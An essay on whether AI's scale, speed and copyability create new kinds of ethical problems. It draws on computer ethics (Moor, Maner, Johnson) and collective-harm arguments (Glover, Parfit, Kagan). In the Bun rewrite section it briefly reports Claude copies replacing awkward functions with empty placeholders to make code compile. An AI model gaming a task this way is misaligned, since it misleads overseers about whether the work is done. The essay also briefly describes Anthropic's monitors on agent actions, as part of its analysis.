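# When differences of scale, speed and copyability become differences in kind for AI ethics

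## What would make a change of scale, speed or copying a change in kind?

People have long manipulated one another, handed their work to others and spied on their neighbours, and there are settled views in moral philosophy and law about when each of these is wrong. AI systems can now write persuasive messages, run errands for people and watch camera feeds, faster than any person could and in as many copies as their owners will pay for. AI ethicists disagree about whether the old problems have only grown, so that the old judgements and rules still fit them, or whether enough growth turns them into different problems.

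The two sides usually frame the question as one of degree or kind. A difference in degree is more or less of the same effect, so people can judge it by the same reasons and handle it with the same rules. A difference in kind brings a new type of effect, a new reason why an act is wrong, or a need for a different sort of rule. Philosophers had the same debate earlier about ordinary computers.

The argument's current form comes from *Will AI Take Your Job?* (2025), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. They argue that AI already has definite advantages over even very skilled humans, despite the failures people take comfort in, such as an AI tool recommending glue as a pizza topping. They group these advantages into speed, scale, scope (the range of tasks one system can do) and sophistication (how many factors it can weigh at once), and suggest that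 changes of degree in these areas may become changes in kind.

Schneier had been developing this idea for some years. On his blog, Schneier on Security (2024), he predicted that AI would affect society mostly by doing things that humans already do well, and added that "when an AI takes over a human task, the task changes." His examples were AI stock traders, which worry people because they are fast, and AI-run social media accounts, which worry people because there are so many. He had been blunter in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), where he wrote without qualification that AI systems able to find and exploit loopholes in laws and markets would be a difference in kind. His example there was high-frequency trading, in which computers do what traders always did, but at a speed that the designers of early markets neither intended nor anticipated. The 2025 claim is only that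 the change may happen. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open which changes count, how large they must be, and in what respect the result is different.

### Scale, speed and copying

Speed and scale carry most of the argument about manipulation, delegation and surveillance. Copyability, which is not on Schneier and Sanders's list, matters as well. All three matter most for AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools with limited supervision. The philosopher Seth Lazar was writing about such systems when they were still rudimentary. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, describes a language model that calls on other software, looks at the result and picks its next step towards a goal, where a simple chatbot would answer and wait. Agents have since become much more capable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by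 METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, of "at least" 16 hours for the company's Claude Mythos Preview, at the upper end of what METR's tests could measure. (The hours are those a skilled person would need for the task.)

Scale is how many times a system performs an act, or how many people the act reaches. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published figures on its own use of agents, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it goes ahead. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system looks at the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly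 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts this at one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. The system sends about 50 of them to a person.

Growth is visible outside Anthropic too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. Anthropic's coding agent made 4.5% of the public commits, so the total is poor evidence of how much of the growth any one company's agents caused.

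Speed is how quickly a system acts compared with the time people need to notice and respond, so even a fast machine counts as slow if someone can comfortably keep up with it. The best-documented recent example is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had copies of Claude do the work in May 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that the job took 11 days, with Sumner as the supervising engineer. At its peak the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, faster than anyone reads code, and Sumner did not try to read it all. He guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. It was a favourable case, because the job was close to line-for-line translation and Bun already had a test suite with over a million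 checks that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Nineteen known faults still got through, and his team has since fixed them.

In a study Anthropic made of its own staff, agents spent 80% of their session time waiting for a person to reply, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The agents' combined working hours overtook those of the staff in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. The study estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day just to read what their agents produce in a day.

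An AI system is copyable if someone can duplicate it exactly and cheaply, so that many instances share the same dispositions. Sumner ran about 64 copies of Claude at once. According to the statistics on Bun's site, this cost around $165,000, or roughly $230 a day per copy if all 64 ran throughout. Sixty-four human engineers would differ in temperament, some careful and some not, but the copies all had the same temperament, and Sumner could vary only what he told each one and what he let it see. Some wrote code, while others saw only the change and were told to assume that it was wrong. Copying can spread both faults and corrections widely and cheaply. At one stage Claude took an instruction to get the code to compile as permission to replace awkward functions with empty placeholders. Sumner added a rule to the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

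Copyability is distinct from scale, though the two are easy to confuse because AI systems usually reach scale by being copied. A large call centre has scale without copyability, because its staff differ from one another, and a leaflet can reach a million homes with no agent involved.

Nearly all of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, as he discloses in his post. The developer Simon Willison made one outside check. He found the names of 563 Rust source files in the released version of Anthropic's coding tool (Willison, 2026), which is good evidence that the new code is in daily use, though not of the time or cost. There is less outside evidence for the agent counts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 leading agents and found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. Anthropic is more open than that, and in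 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* it promises to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data. METR has already reviewed the pace of development there, but not the number of agents, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a co-founder's admission that the company redacted much of that review. The ethical argument depends little on the exact values, however. If the true number of agents were 10,000, the case for a change in kind would be about as strong or weak as before, because a large number alone does not establish such a change.

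### Five things "new" can mean

When someone says that AI has made an old problem new, they could mean any of five things.

1. **More of the same effect.** The act happens more often or reaches more people, and each instance does what earlier instances did. This is a difference in degree.
2. **A new type of effect.** The growth produces something that the act did not produce at its old size. The legal scholars Mark McKenna and Woodrow Hartzog draw their line here, between scale that is merely more and scale that is different.
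3. **A new wrong-making reason.** A wrong-making reason is the feature of an act that explains why it is wrong, such as deceit, unfairness or harm. It is new in this sense if it did not apply to the act before, even if it is perfectly familiar from other acts.
4. **A need for a new sort of rule or institution.** The existing rules stop working, and applying them more strictly or hiring more people to enforce them does not help.
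5. **A need for a new basic moral principle.** Nothing in existing moral thought, however carefully anyone applies it, explains what is wrong.

Unsolicited mail shows how a change of scale can produce a new type of effect. Suppose a shopkeeper writes to fifty strangers about a sale. Each of them loses a few seconds, and the shopkeeper loses an afternoon and the price of fifty stamps. Sending an email takes almost no time or money, so the shopkeeper can write to fifty million people instead. Part of the result is more lost seconds. But once most of the messages in an inbox are junk, people stop trusting it and install filters. The filters make mistakes, and somebody misses a hospital appointment because the reminder went into the wrong folder. The fifty letters did not cause harms of this type.

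Bulk email also needed new rules. Governments rarely had to limit advertising letters by law, because the cost of postage already limited them. Once email removed that cost, many countries passed laws on bulk commercial email, and mail providers built spam filters.

It is harder to say whether spam is wrong for a new reason. Much of it is fraudulent, and fraud was already wrong in a single letter. But even a sender who honestly advertises a real sale makes a small profit by making a shared channel less useful, and leaves the burden to other people. That objection is new to mail, since it did not apply to the shopkeeper, who paid for his own mailings. It doesn't require a new moral principle, however, because people have objected for centuries to farmers who put too many cows on a common pasture for the same reason.

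In a case from American government, by contrast, scale added a new effect but no new reason why the main act was wrong. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic alike. According to the Belfer Center essay, 22 million comments came in, perhaps half of them under stolen identities. The main wrong was signing someone else's name to an opinion, and it was present in the first fake comment. But an agency that receives a few forged letters can still learn something from the rest, whereas one that receives comments of which half may be forged can learn very little about public opinion by counting them. The commenting software of 2017 was also crude, and much of its output was repetitive.

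A need for new rules can also arise when the effects stay the same. A bug in Sumner's translated code is bad for the same reasons as a bug in hand-written code, but the usual safeguard, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes in, no longer held. With more than a million added lines, Sumner relied on the tests and on the reviewing copies. He read a good deal of the code himself, but much of his checking went into whether those copies were catching mistakes, and when something went wrong he corrected the process that wrote the code instead of the code. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic generally. If only the size of the problem has changed, this could be a staffing problem, and enough extra reviewers would restore the old rule. That is probably right at a few times the old volume but much less convincing at 1,300 lines a minute,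 though it is not obvious where it stops being true.

Most disputes on this subject confuse these levels. One person says that mass fake comments are a new problem because they stop public consultations from working. Another replies that impersonation has always been wrong. Both are correct, and their claims don't conflict. Lazar describes a similar split among researchers who study responsible AI. One camp sees language models as essentially nothing new, with the familiar faults of earlier AI, such as concentrated power and exploited labour. The other focuses on a future machine intelligence that could wipe out humanity. The first camp is talking mostly about reasons and the second mostly about effects. Lazar grants that both have some merit but thinks they miss the middle ground, where he expects agents to have strange and unpredictable effects on society.

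He also names the "mimetic fallacy", the assumption that the norms for an AI agent in a given situation must be the norms for a human in the same situation. If it is a fallacy, sceptics cannot settle how people should judge or regulate an agent by showing that it does just what a clerk or a salesman used to do. But different norms for agents could still rest on the same old principles, just as lorry drivers face stricter rules than cyclists although both sets of rules are meant to prevent injury.

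Evidence that settles one of these questions will often leave the others open. Whether there is a new type of effect is a factual question that measurement could in principle answer. Better figures will not decide whether there is a new reason, because that takes moral argument. Anyone who claims that a new rule is needed must show that the old one fails and would still fail with more money and staff. The claim that a new basic principle is needed is by far the hardest to establish and the easiest for sceptics to rebut. Schneier and Sanders do not need that claim. A case for new surveillance law, for example, could succeed on effects alone, without changing any moral principle.

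## How was the argument made about earlier machines, and how was it answered?

The idea that a change in quantity can turn into a change in quality is much older than computers. Hegel made it part of his logic, and Engels devoted a chapter to it in *Anti-Dühring* (1877). The usual example is water, which stays liquid as it gets hotter until it boils and turns to steam.

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the idea a scientific form in his essay "More Is Different" (1972). *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (Strogatz, Walker and colleagues, 2022) summarises his argument that chemistry obeys the laws of physics, but nobody could work out chemistry from physics alone, because new properties appear at each level of complexity. Anderson ended with a joke in which Scott Fitzgerald says the rich are different from us and Hemingway replies that yes, they have more money. (The exchange is apocryphal,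 according to a Financial Times article quoted in the blog post *Money and more is different* (2020).) Anderson thought the joke summed up his point, but Hemingway's reply also fits the view that only the amount has changed.

We can't tell from physics whether wrongs change in kind as water does. But in Anderson's version, new properties appear while the basic laws stay the same. The ethical counterpart would be a new type of effect, and perhaps even a need for new rules, without a new basic principle.

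In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) argued that all earlier ethics had assumed, without saying so, that the human condition was fixed, that people could readily tell what was good for human beings, and that nobody's actions reached very far. On his account, people believed that farming and fishing did nature no lasting harm, so ethics could leave nature out. Ethics judged acts by their immediate effects on people alive at the same time, and no one blamed a well-meaning person for remote effects he had not intended.

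Jonas thought modern technology had broken these assumptions. People can now damage the whole biosphere, often irreversibly. The effects also accumulate, so each generation acts in a world that earlier acts have already altered, and past experience is a poor guide to it. Jonas thought the old morality of justice, charity and honesty still held in everyday dealings between people. But for humanity's collective actions he proposed a new imperative, that people should act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

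Jonas contrasted this with Kant's rule that each person should act only on a principle that he could will everyone to follow. Jonas pointed out that a person can will a good life for people now and no humanity later without contradiction, so Kant's test doesn't forbid it. Kant also asked people only to imagine everyone acting on the same principle, whereas the effects of technology actually add up across everyone who uses it.

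A utilitarian could reply that none of this needs a new principle, because anyone who counts the happiness of future people already has a reason to leave them a habitable planet. But Jonas's duty goes further, since he held that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness persistently outweighed happiness. That duty is the best candidate in this debate for a new basic principle. Yet he conceded that its ultimate grounding "can only be metaphysical", and the growth of human power does not supply that grounding. A duty not to end human life may have held all along, even though it had nothing to apply to until people became able to end it.

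### Vacuums and muddles

Moor argued in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) that a typical problem in the field arises from a policy vacuum, in which computers let people do something new and either no rule covers it or the existing rules seem inadequate. Often people can't just write the missing rule, because they are also in a conceptual muddle about what they are dealing with. For example, legislators who want to protect computer programs first have to decide whether a program is more like an idea, which nobody can own, the expression of an idea, which copyright covers, or a process, which a patent might cover. They also have to decide whether the machine-readable version of a program is a copy of the human-readable one.

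Moor argued that computers were revolutionary because of their "logical malleability", meaning that people can shape them to do anything they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. He thought speed, abundance and low price only helped computers spread. Pencils are also cheap and abundant, and a small, fast electric can opener is still only a better can opener. His argument counts against the claim that speed and scale alone can produce a change in kind.

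But one of Moor's own examples is largely about speed. In the 1984 American presidential election, the television networks used computers to project the winner and announced the result while people were still voting in more than half the states. Moor thought this changed the question from how well computers count votes to what a fair election is, because an early projection probably affects how many people vote and for whom. A slower count of the same votes would not have had this effect. The change happens at an identifiable point, when the projection arrives before the polls close.

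### Maner's test for a new problem

The computer ethicist Walter Maner made the boldest claim for novelty. *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (Maner, 1996) distinguished two views. On the weaker one, computers transform some ethical issues so much that the altered issues need separate study. On the stronger one, computers can create new issues that come up nowhere else. Maner thought the weaker view was enough to justify computer ethics as a subject, but he set out to establish the stronger. He had also given up his earlier belief that problems deserve special status merely because computers make them worse, and so agreed with the sceptics on that point.

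An issue is unique, in Maner's sense, if it meets three conditions:

1. Computer technology plays a primary and essential part in it.
2. It exploits some unique property of that technology.
3. It would not have arisen without the technology.

To show that computers are essential to an issue, Maner argued that it has no satisfactory analogy outside computing. A satisfactory analogy must involve some other machine, and people must be able to transfer their moral intuitions from it readily. One of his simpler cases is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that kept the date by counting days from the start of 1900. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768, one more than the system could store. The whole system collapsed, and the staff had to work by hand for a long time. Maner rejected the comparison with a car's odometer, which also runs out of digits and returns to zero, because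 the car's engine and brakes keep working.

Maner's example for "uniquely fast" is a fall in share prices. On 11 September 1986 the Dow Jones index lost 86.61 points, about 4.6% of its value, and it fell again the next day. Some traders were using computers to compare the price of shares with the price of futures, which are contracts to buy shares at a set time and price. When a gap opened between the two, they sold the more expensive one and bought the other. The gaps were small, so the traders had to deal in huge volumes to make it worthwhile, and because their computers all tracked the same prices, many traders found the same gap at once. Ordinary investors then saw prices falling and sold as well. Maner argued that this could not happen without computers. The arithmetic is easy, but prices would have moved by the time someone had done it on paper.

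This shows that the trading needed computers, but not that the ethical problem did. According to the magazine article Maner relied on, many analysts thought computers had accelerated the fall but not started it. Investors had also rushed to sell in 1929, without computers, and there was much the same worry then that people who act sensibly for themselves can ruin one another. Maner does not say who acted wrongly in 1986, or why. At most he has found an old problem in an altered form, which supports only his weaker view.

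The similarity of trading programs mattered as well as their speed. Maner predicted that ordinary investors might one day destabilise the market because their programs would use very similar algorithms and buy and sell at nearly the same moments. These would be correlated decisions, which tend to come out the same way because the same or similar systems make them. Fast traders who disagreed with one another would be less likely to cause this kind of rush.

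The "uniquely cloned" case concerns a computer's ability to copy a file bit for bit, which lets someone "steal" a program without depriving the owner of it. An administrator at Brown University had reportedly called software piracy "ethically indistinguishable from shoplifting or theft". Maner thought this was a mistake, because it matters morally whether the victim loses the thing taken. He asked readers to imagine how different it would be if copying a file destroyed the original.

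Maner was right that copying a program doesn't deprive the owner of it, but that removes one reason why copying might be wrong and doesn't supply a new one. If copying software is wrong, something else must explain why. The obvious candidate is that the copier enjoys the work without paying the person who made it. This is an old complaint, which applies equally to a printer who runs off an unauthorised edition of a novel without taking anyone's book. Maner dismissed photocopiers as an analogy because their copies get worse with each generation, yet even a blurred photocopy leaves the owner with the original. The quality of the copy affects how useful it is, and so perhaps how many sales the author loses, but those are differences in degree.

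Maner's test also makes uniqueness too easy to prove, because a satisfactory analogy must involve a machine. This rules out comparing a market panic to a crowd rushing for the exit of a burning theatre, or software piracy to slipping into a half-empty concert without a ticket, though people can learn something from both comparisons. Moor had applied the label "new" more strictly. Maner counted the theft of half a cent from each of many bank accounts as a unique case, but Moor had described a very similar scheme as "an ordinary case of stealing".

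Maner was also thinking of copies as property. Copies of an AI agent, such as the 64 that translated Bun, take actions too, and his writing on software piracy does not settle the ethical questions this raises.

### Old problems in a changed world

The philosopher Deborah Johnson took a middle position. In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (2001), she proposed that the ethical issues around computers are new species of traditional moral issues. They always involve familiar ideas such as privacy, harm and responsibility, or people would not recognise them as ethical issues. But they also have a new feature that makes the old concepts and norms hard to apply. Ownership is an ancient subject, for example, but nobody before computers had to decide who owned a sequence of steps written in ones and zeros.

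The most useful part of her account explains where the new feature comes from. People always act by some physical means, which she calls the instrumentation of action, and they take those means for granted in their moral norms. Spoken words vanish unless someone remembers them, while the same words in an email stay on a computer until someone makes the effort to remove them. A customer who pays cash at an old-fashioned till just gets the goods. In a computerised shop, the same purchase also creates a lasting record, which the owner can combine with other records to build a profile of the customer.

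A norm's presupposition is a fact about the world that the norm relies on without stating, such as the cost of watching someone. Johnson noted that a company could always have recorded every sale and filmed every movement of its employees. This was difficult and expensive, but computers made it instantaneous and effortless to record sales and routine work. She therefore said that computers had enhanced this possibility rather than created it. But if a rule relied on the difficulty, a fall in cost can be enough to undermine it, much as junk mail needed new rules once senders no longer had to pay for postage.

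Johnson was equally critical of what she called the traditionalist account, the view that the old rules only need extending, though she accepted much of it. People do write emails as though they were letters, and it makes sense to use what they already know about property and confidential conversations. But somebody has to choose the comparison, and the sender can expect little privacy if email is like a postcard and much more if it is like a sealed letter. With software, Johnson argued, there was no right answer for lawyers to find, because policymakers partly made software what it is by deciding how to treat it in law.

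She also objected on moral grounds. People who always copy existing arrangements onto a new technology assume that those arrangements were ideal. Many early programmers saw that software could be available to everyone, since copying a program takes nothing from its holder. Anyone who mechanically extended property law would never have considered this.

In *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics* (1998), Moor thought that an earlier version of her account still understated the change. New cases can alter the category they belong to, or as he put it, "the novelty of the species sometimes infects the genus." His example was American copyright. Early in the twentieth century, an attempt to copyright piano rolls, the punched paper that operates a player piano, failed because people could not read them. In the 1960s programmers submitted human-readable printouts of their programs,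 although they wanted to protect the version inside the machine. The authorities extended copyright to machine-readable programs and later to programs built into chips. By then, Moor observed, some of what copyright protected looked more like an invention than a literary work.

Johnson's and Moor's positions were fairly close. In 2001 Johnson accepted that new species sometimes challenge the traditional categories. Although Moor emphasized that concepts shift, he held that nearly all people share core values such as life, happiness, freedom and security, and that they can use these values to judge policies for which no custom or law yet exists.

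### Principles that fail and principles that are hard to apply

Much of the disagreement came from the word "unique". Himma (2007), in *Foundational issues in information ethics*, distinguished several meanings. He quickly rejected the most extreme, that some acts involving computers need moral categories beyond the obligatory, the permissible, the good and so on. Two other meanings matter more here. The one he called the normative thesis is that existing ethical theories do not cover some computer problems, so even a perfectly intelligent observer could not resolve them with those theories alone. The epistemological thesis is that the theories may cover the problems, but people cannot see how because the usual analogies are missing.

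Himma placed Maner under the epistemological thesis, and this exposes a gap in Maner's argument. Maner concluded that the lack of an analogy forces people to "formulate new moral principles". But even if all his examples succeeded, they could show at most that people have trouble seeing how the old principles apply, which doesn't prove that those principles are inadequate.

Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, were just as doubtful about Maner's examples and considered none of them uncontroversially unique. They did not expect to find a unique example, since significant moral issues rarely belong to a single field. They added that even a special problem may require only some adaptation of older theories, and gave abortion as an example from medicine.

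They also objected that Johnson's metaphor does not settle whether a new species is a trivial variation or so unlike its ancestors that it needs its own approach. This objection is fair, because the metaphor fits both cases. Their other complaint was that she does not say which ethical theory to apply. This matters less to the question of degree or kind, since a Kantian and a utilitarian can disagree about software piracy while both relying on theories older than software.

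Floridi and Sanders did defend a version of the normative thesis. They thought that standard theories were inadequate and proposed "information ethics", in which everything that exists, considered as information, has at least a minimal claim to respect. They doubted the standard theories partly because nobody had predicted the problems of computing and people perceive them as radically new. But a principle can cover a case that nobody predicted, so people's surprise does not show that the theories were inadequate. Floridi had argued the point more fully elsewhere, but in this paper they did not name a computing problem and show that the older theories could not resolve it.

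### What became of the hard cases

Johnson reported in 2001 that laws and customs had already filled the early vacuums over the ownership of software and the privacy of computer files. The copying case came closest to supporting Maner's argument. In 1994 a federal judge dismissed a fraud case against David LaMacchia, an MIT student who had let people exchange commercial software over the internet for free. Criminal copyright law did not apply to him because he had made no money, and the judge refused to let prosecutors use the wire fraud law instead. In 1997 Congress passed the No Electronic Theft Act, which made copying above a certain value a crime even when nobody profits. The Act's name used the word "theft", which Maner had objected to.

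The old law seems to have assumed that large-scale copying was expensive, so only people who hoped to make money would bother. Once copying cost almost nothing, a student could do it out of generosity. Congress had to change the rule, but the reason behind it was the one copyright had always relied on, that people who make things should be able to earn money from them.

The market case led to a different sort of rule. After the much larger crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall too far, with the familiar aim of preventing a panic. Maner had also argued that because computers are so adaptable, people have a special duty to make them usable by those with disabilities. In 1998 Congress required federal agencies to make their electronic technology accessible, on the same grounds of equal treatment that already justified ramps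 and lifts. Maner also worried that obsolete file formats would cut later generations off from their own history, but he admitted that the underlying moral issue was "as old as civilization itself".

So several of his cases needed new rules, but none clearly needed a new basic principle. This supports Johnson more than Maner, but it doesn't prove that the old principles were the best ones to use. Legislators use principles they already have, and their success with software shows only that those principles could be applied to it. The programmers who wanted a general rule that everyone could freely copy software got that freedom only for some programs, through licences that themselves depend on copyright.

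## How can many small or permissible acts add up to a different wrong?

In Maner's example, a programmer at a bank writes code that moves half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts into his own. He collects $6,000 a year, while each customer loses six cents, too little to notice. The scheme has three unusual features. Each transfer costs almost nothing, so the programmer can profit from sums that a clerk with a ledger would lose money by stealing. Once the code is running, it needs no further attention. And nobody loses anything that matters to them, so the scheme looks like "a kind of stealing that requires no taking", or at least no taking of anything valuable.

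The programmer commits part of the wrong with the first half-cent, because he secretly takes money that isn't his. This is presumably why Moor called a similar scheme ordinary stealing. But a year of these transfers, about 1.2 million, is much worse than a single one. The obvious explanation is aggregation, which means judging an act or a practice by adding up its small effects on many people. The programmer's profit doesn't explain the difference, since the customers would lose just as much if he sent the money to a stranger. Aggregation works easily for money, because 100,000 losses of six cents come to $6,000. It is less clear what to add up when the effect on each person is a discomfort or a lost pleasure too slight to feel.

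### One bean from every plate

The philosopher Jonathan Glover invented a case of this sort in 1975. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's plateful. The next week they return with moral qualms. Each lunch consists of 100 baked beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The bandits leave pleased, believing they have done no harm, because the pleasure of a single bean is "below the discrimination threshold" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), and nobody could tell a lunch with it from a lunch without it. But all 10,000 beans are gone again, and the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

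Glover thought the bandits had done exactly as much harm as the week before, because each took a hundredth of a lunch from a hundred people, which comes to one lunch. He was applying what he called the principle of divisibility, which Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises for students. When a harm builds up from contributions too small to detect, each contribution counts as a fraction of the detectable harm, not zero. Glover distinguished these cases from those with an absolute threshold, such as elections, where one vote creates the majority and further votes change nothing.

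### The harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit made the case harder by replacing the beans with pain. In what he called the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has his own victim and turns the switch on a machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single turn, but a thousand turns leave him in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

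Parfit believed that each torturer acts just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days, and he offered two explanations. One, like Glover's, is that small effects add up. Each torturer makes a thousand people suffer very slightly more, and the total equals the agony he used to inflict on one person. This explanation assumes that pain can get worse by an amount nobody notices, which many people deny.

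Parfit defended the assumption with a case about helping people. A thousand altruists each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water will be shared equally among a thousand intensely thirsty men. Suppose that a man who has already had a tenth of a pint can't notice another thousandth. If a difference that nobody notices is no difference, then the men are as thirsty with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, and so on up to 1,000. Then a whole pint would do no more for a man's thirst than a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. So either pain can change without anyone noticing, or a man's thirst can be at least as bad after each added pint as before it and still be less bad at the end. Parfit accepted that pain can change unnoticed.

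On Parfit's other explanation, which does not depend on this, an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He added that the act is wrong only when the person knows that people will suffer if enough others do the same, and believes that enough will. Someone who leans on the button by accident is therefore not acting wrongly.

The two explanations lead to different conclusions about a torturer who turns up alone one morning, when the victims happen to be in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses his button, with the same tiny effect on each victim as on any other day. He acts as wrongly as ever if the wrong depends on the effects of his act, but does nothing wrong if it depends on his act belonging to a harmful set, because there is no set. Parfit at first recommended the appeal to sets as the less controversial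 of the two. According to McMahan's *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021), Parfit later preferred to appeal to single acts, because he couldn't see why it should matter whether someone adds to harm done by other people or by nature.

McMahan thinks adding up effects is not enough either. He imagines a thousand "Inflictors", each of whom gives a barely perceptible pain to a thousand people, with no victim in common, so that a million people are mildly annoyed for eight hours. Each Inflictor causes the same total pain as a torturer whose shocks are equally slight, yet it is hard to believe that she acts as badly. McMahan's explanation is that the seriousness of a wrong depends partly on how great a harm it contributes to for each victim, and only the torturers' shocks combine to cause anyone agony.

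The bank programmer is an Inflictor because each customer loses only six cents a year. But if a thousand programmers ran the same scheme against the same accounts, each customer would lose $60 a year, and some would miss it. Each programmer would be doing exactly what the first one did alone, but on McMahan's view each act would be worse because it would contribute to a loss that mattered to someone. Scale would therefore add a new reason why the act is wrong, although that kind of reason is very familiar.

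### Does one contribution make a difference?

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have particular trouble with these cases. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines thousands of factories whose tall chimneys scatter toxins so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. Together the factories make many people ill. But each owner can say that one molecule more or less doesn't affect anyone's health, so stopping would do no good.

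Kagan argues that each act in these cases does make a difference, or at least may make one. He doesn't think consequentialists can solve the problem by giving each owner an equal share of the blame, because belonging to a group that does harm doesn't show that one's own act had any bad results. In one of his examples, a supermarket orders chickens in crates of 25, so every twenty-fifth sale triggers another order. Most customers then have no effect, but one in 25 causes the farm to send 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know where she is in the sequence should expect, on average, to be responsible for one chicken, just as if the shop had ordered it for her.

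The argument depends on there being a trigger, which is easier to find in a supermarket's ordering system than in a torture chamber. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, retells Parfit's case with a single victim and a dial that has a thousand settings. Each torturer turns the dial up one notch. The victim feels nothing at the start and excruciating pain at the end, so it seems that at least one notch must have made a difference. Nefsky had objected in a 2011 reply to Kagan that this doesn't follow. The dial may be like a strip of paint that shades from red to orange in steps too fine to see, although the two ends clearly look different. If pain works like that, there is no decisive notch, so no torturer has even a small chance of turning it.

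Richard Yetter Chappell replied on Kagan's side in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), arguing that such cases are always misdescribed. Either many of the contributions each make a very small difference, or a few of them trigger a large one, and the expected harm is much the same either way. This is convincing for anyone who already accepts that pain can get worse unnoticed, but the other side denies that it can. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, fairly concludes that Nefsky found serious faults in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion was false.

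Nefsky asks how Parfit's appeal to sets can determine who belongs to the set. Each of the 1,000 torturers can say that the victim would have felt the same without his notch, so his act is not among those that did the harm. Parfit tried to state who was in the group, but he later admitted that his principles left out the people he wanted to include.

### When one agent performs the whole set

The bank programmer has none of these excuses. He can't say that the other transfers would have happened without him, because his own code makes them. Nobody has to divide the blame or work out whether a particular half-cent was decisive. He chose whether to run the program, and that choice made a difference of $6,000 a year. He is like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, a case Parfit thought easy to explain. That torturer turned the switch a thousand times himself, so people can judge him by the total effect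 of his actions.

Anyone who runs every instance of an automated system is in the same position. Some harms used to require a thousand people, each of whom had a small excuse. An operator who causes the same harm with a thousand copies of an AI agent is answerable for all of it. This makes the moral question easier, because even a consequentialist who thinks Nefsky was right about the dial can condemn someone who turns it all the way up.

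The same reasoning applies when each small act is permissible. Anyone may read a stranger's public web page and write down what it says. But if someone uses software to do this for every page belonging to millions of people, the harmlessness of a single visit doesn't show that the whole project is harmless. People had little reason to ask whether such projects were acceptable when they took too much labour to be practical.

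Automation doesn't completely remove the puzzle, however. If several thousand companies each send millions of junk emails, any one of them can say, like Kagan's factory owners, that inboxes would be just as useless without its emails. Having a single agent also doesn't settle whether effects that nobody notices are harms. A company that wastes one second of a hundred million people's time wastes more than three years in total, but each person loses only a second.

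### More, or different

In all these cases, the type of harm stays the same however many people cause it. The villagers still lose their lunch, and the victims are still in pain. In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, McKenna and Hartzog (2026) focus on cases where new types of effect appear, which they call "scale is different". They use "scale is more" for growth in the same types of effect.

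A difference in scale can be only a difference of degree even if the effects don't grow in proportion, and even if it reverses a legal judgement. American courts often test for negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose each run of a machine has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $50,000 of damage, and a single $1,000 guard would prevent it. The expected damage is $500 over 1,000 runs and $1,500 over 3,000, so the owner is negligent to leave off the guard in the second case but not in the first. The extra runs change the judgement only by adding more of the same expected damage.

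In *Regulating at Scale*, Ohm (2018) criticises laws that assume harm grows in proportion to the number of people affected. Penalties often multiply a fixed sum by the number of victims, such as $10,000 for each person wiretapped or around $40,000 for each child monitored without parental consent. Ohm thinks this makes penalties too low for the largest platforms, whose power and capacity for harm grow faster than their number of users. In a passage that McKenna and Hartzog quote, he argues that a platform with a billion users is more than a hundred times as dangerous as one with ten million.

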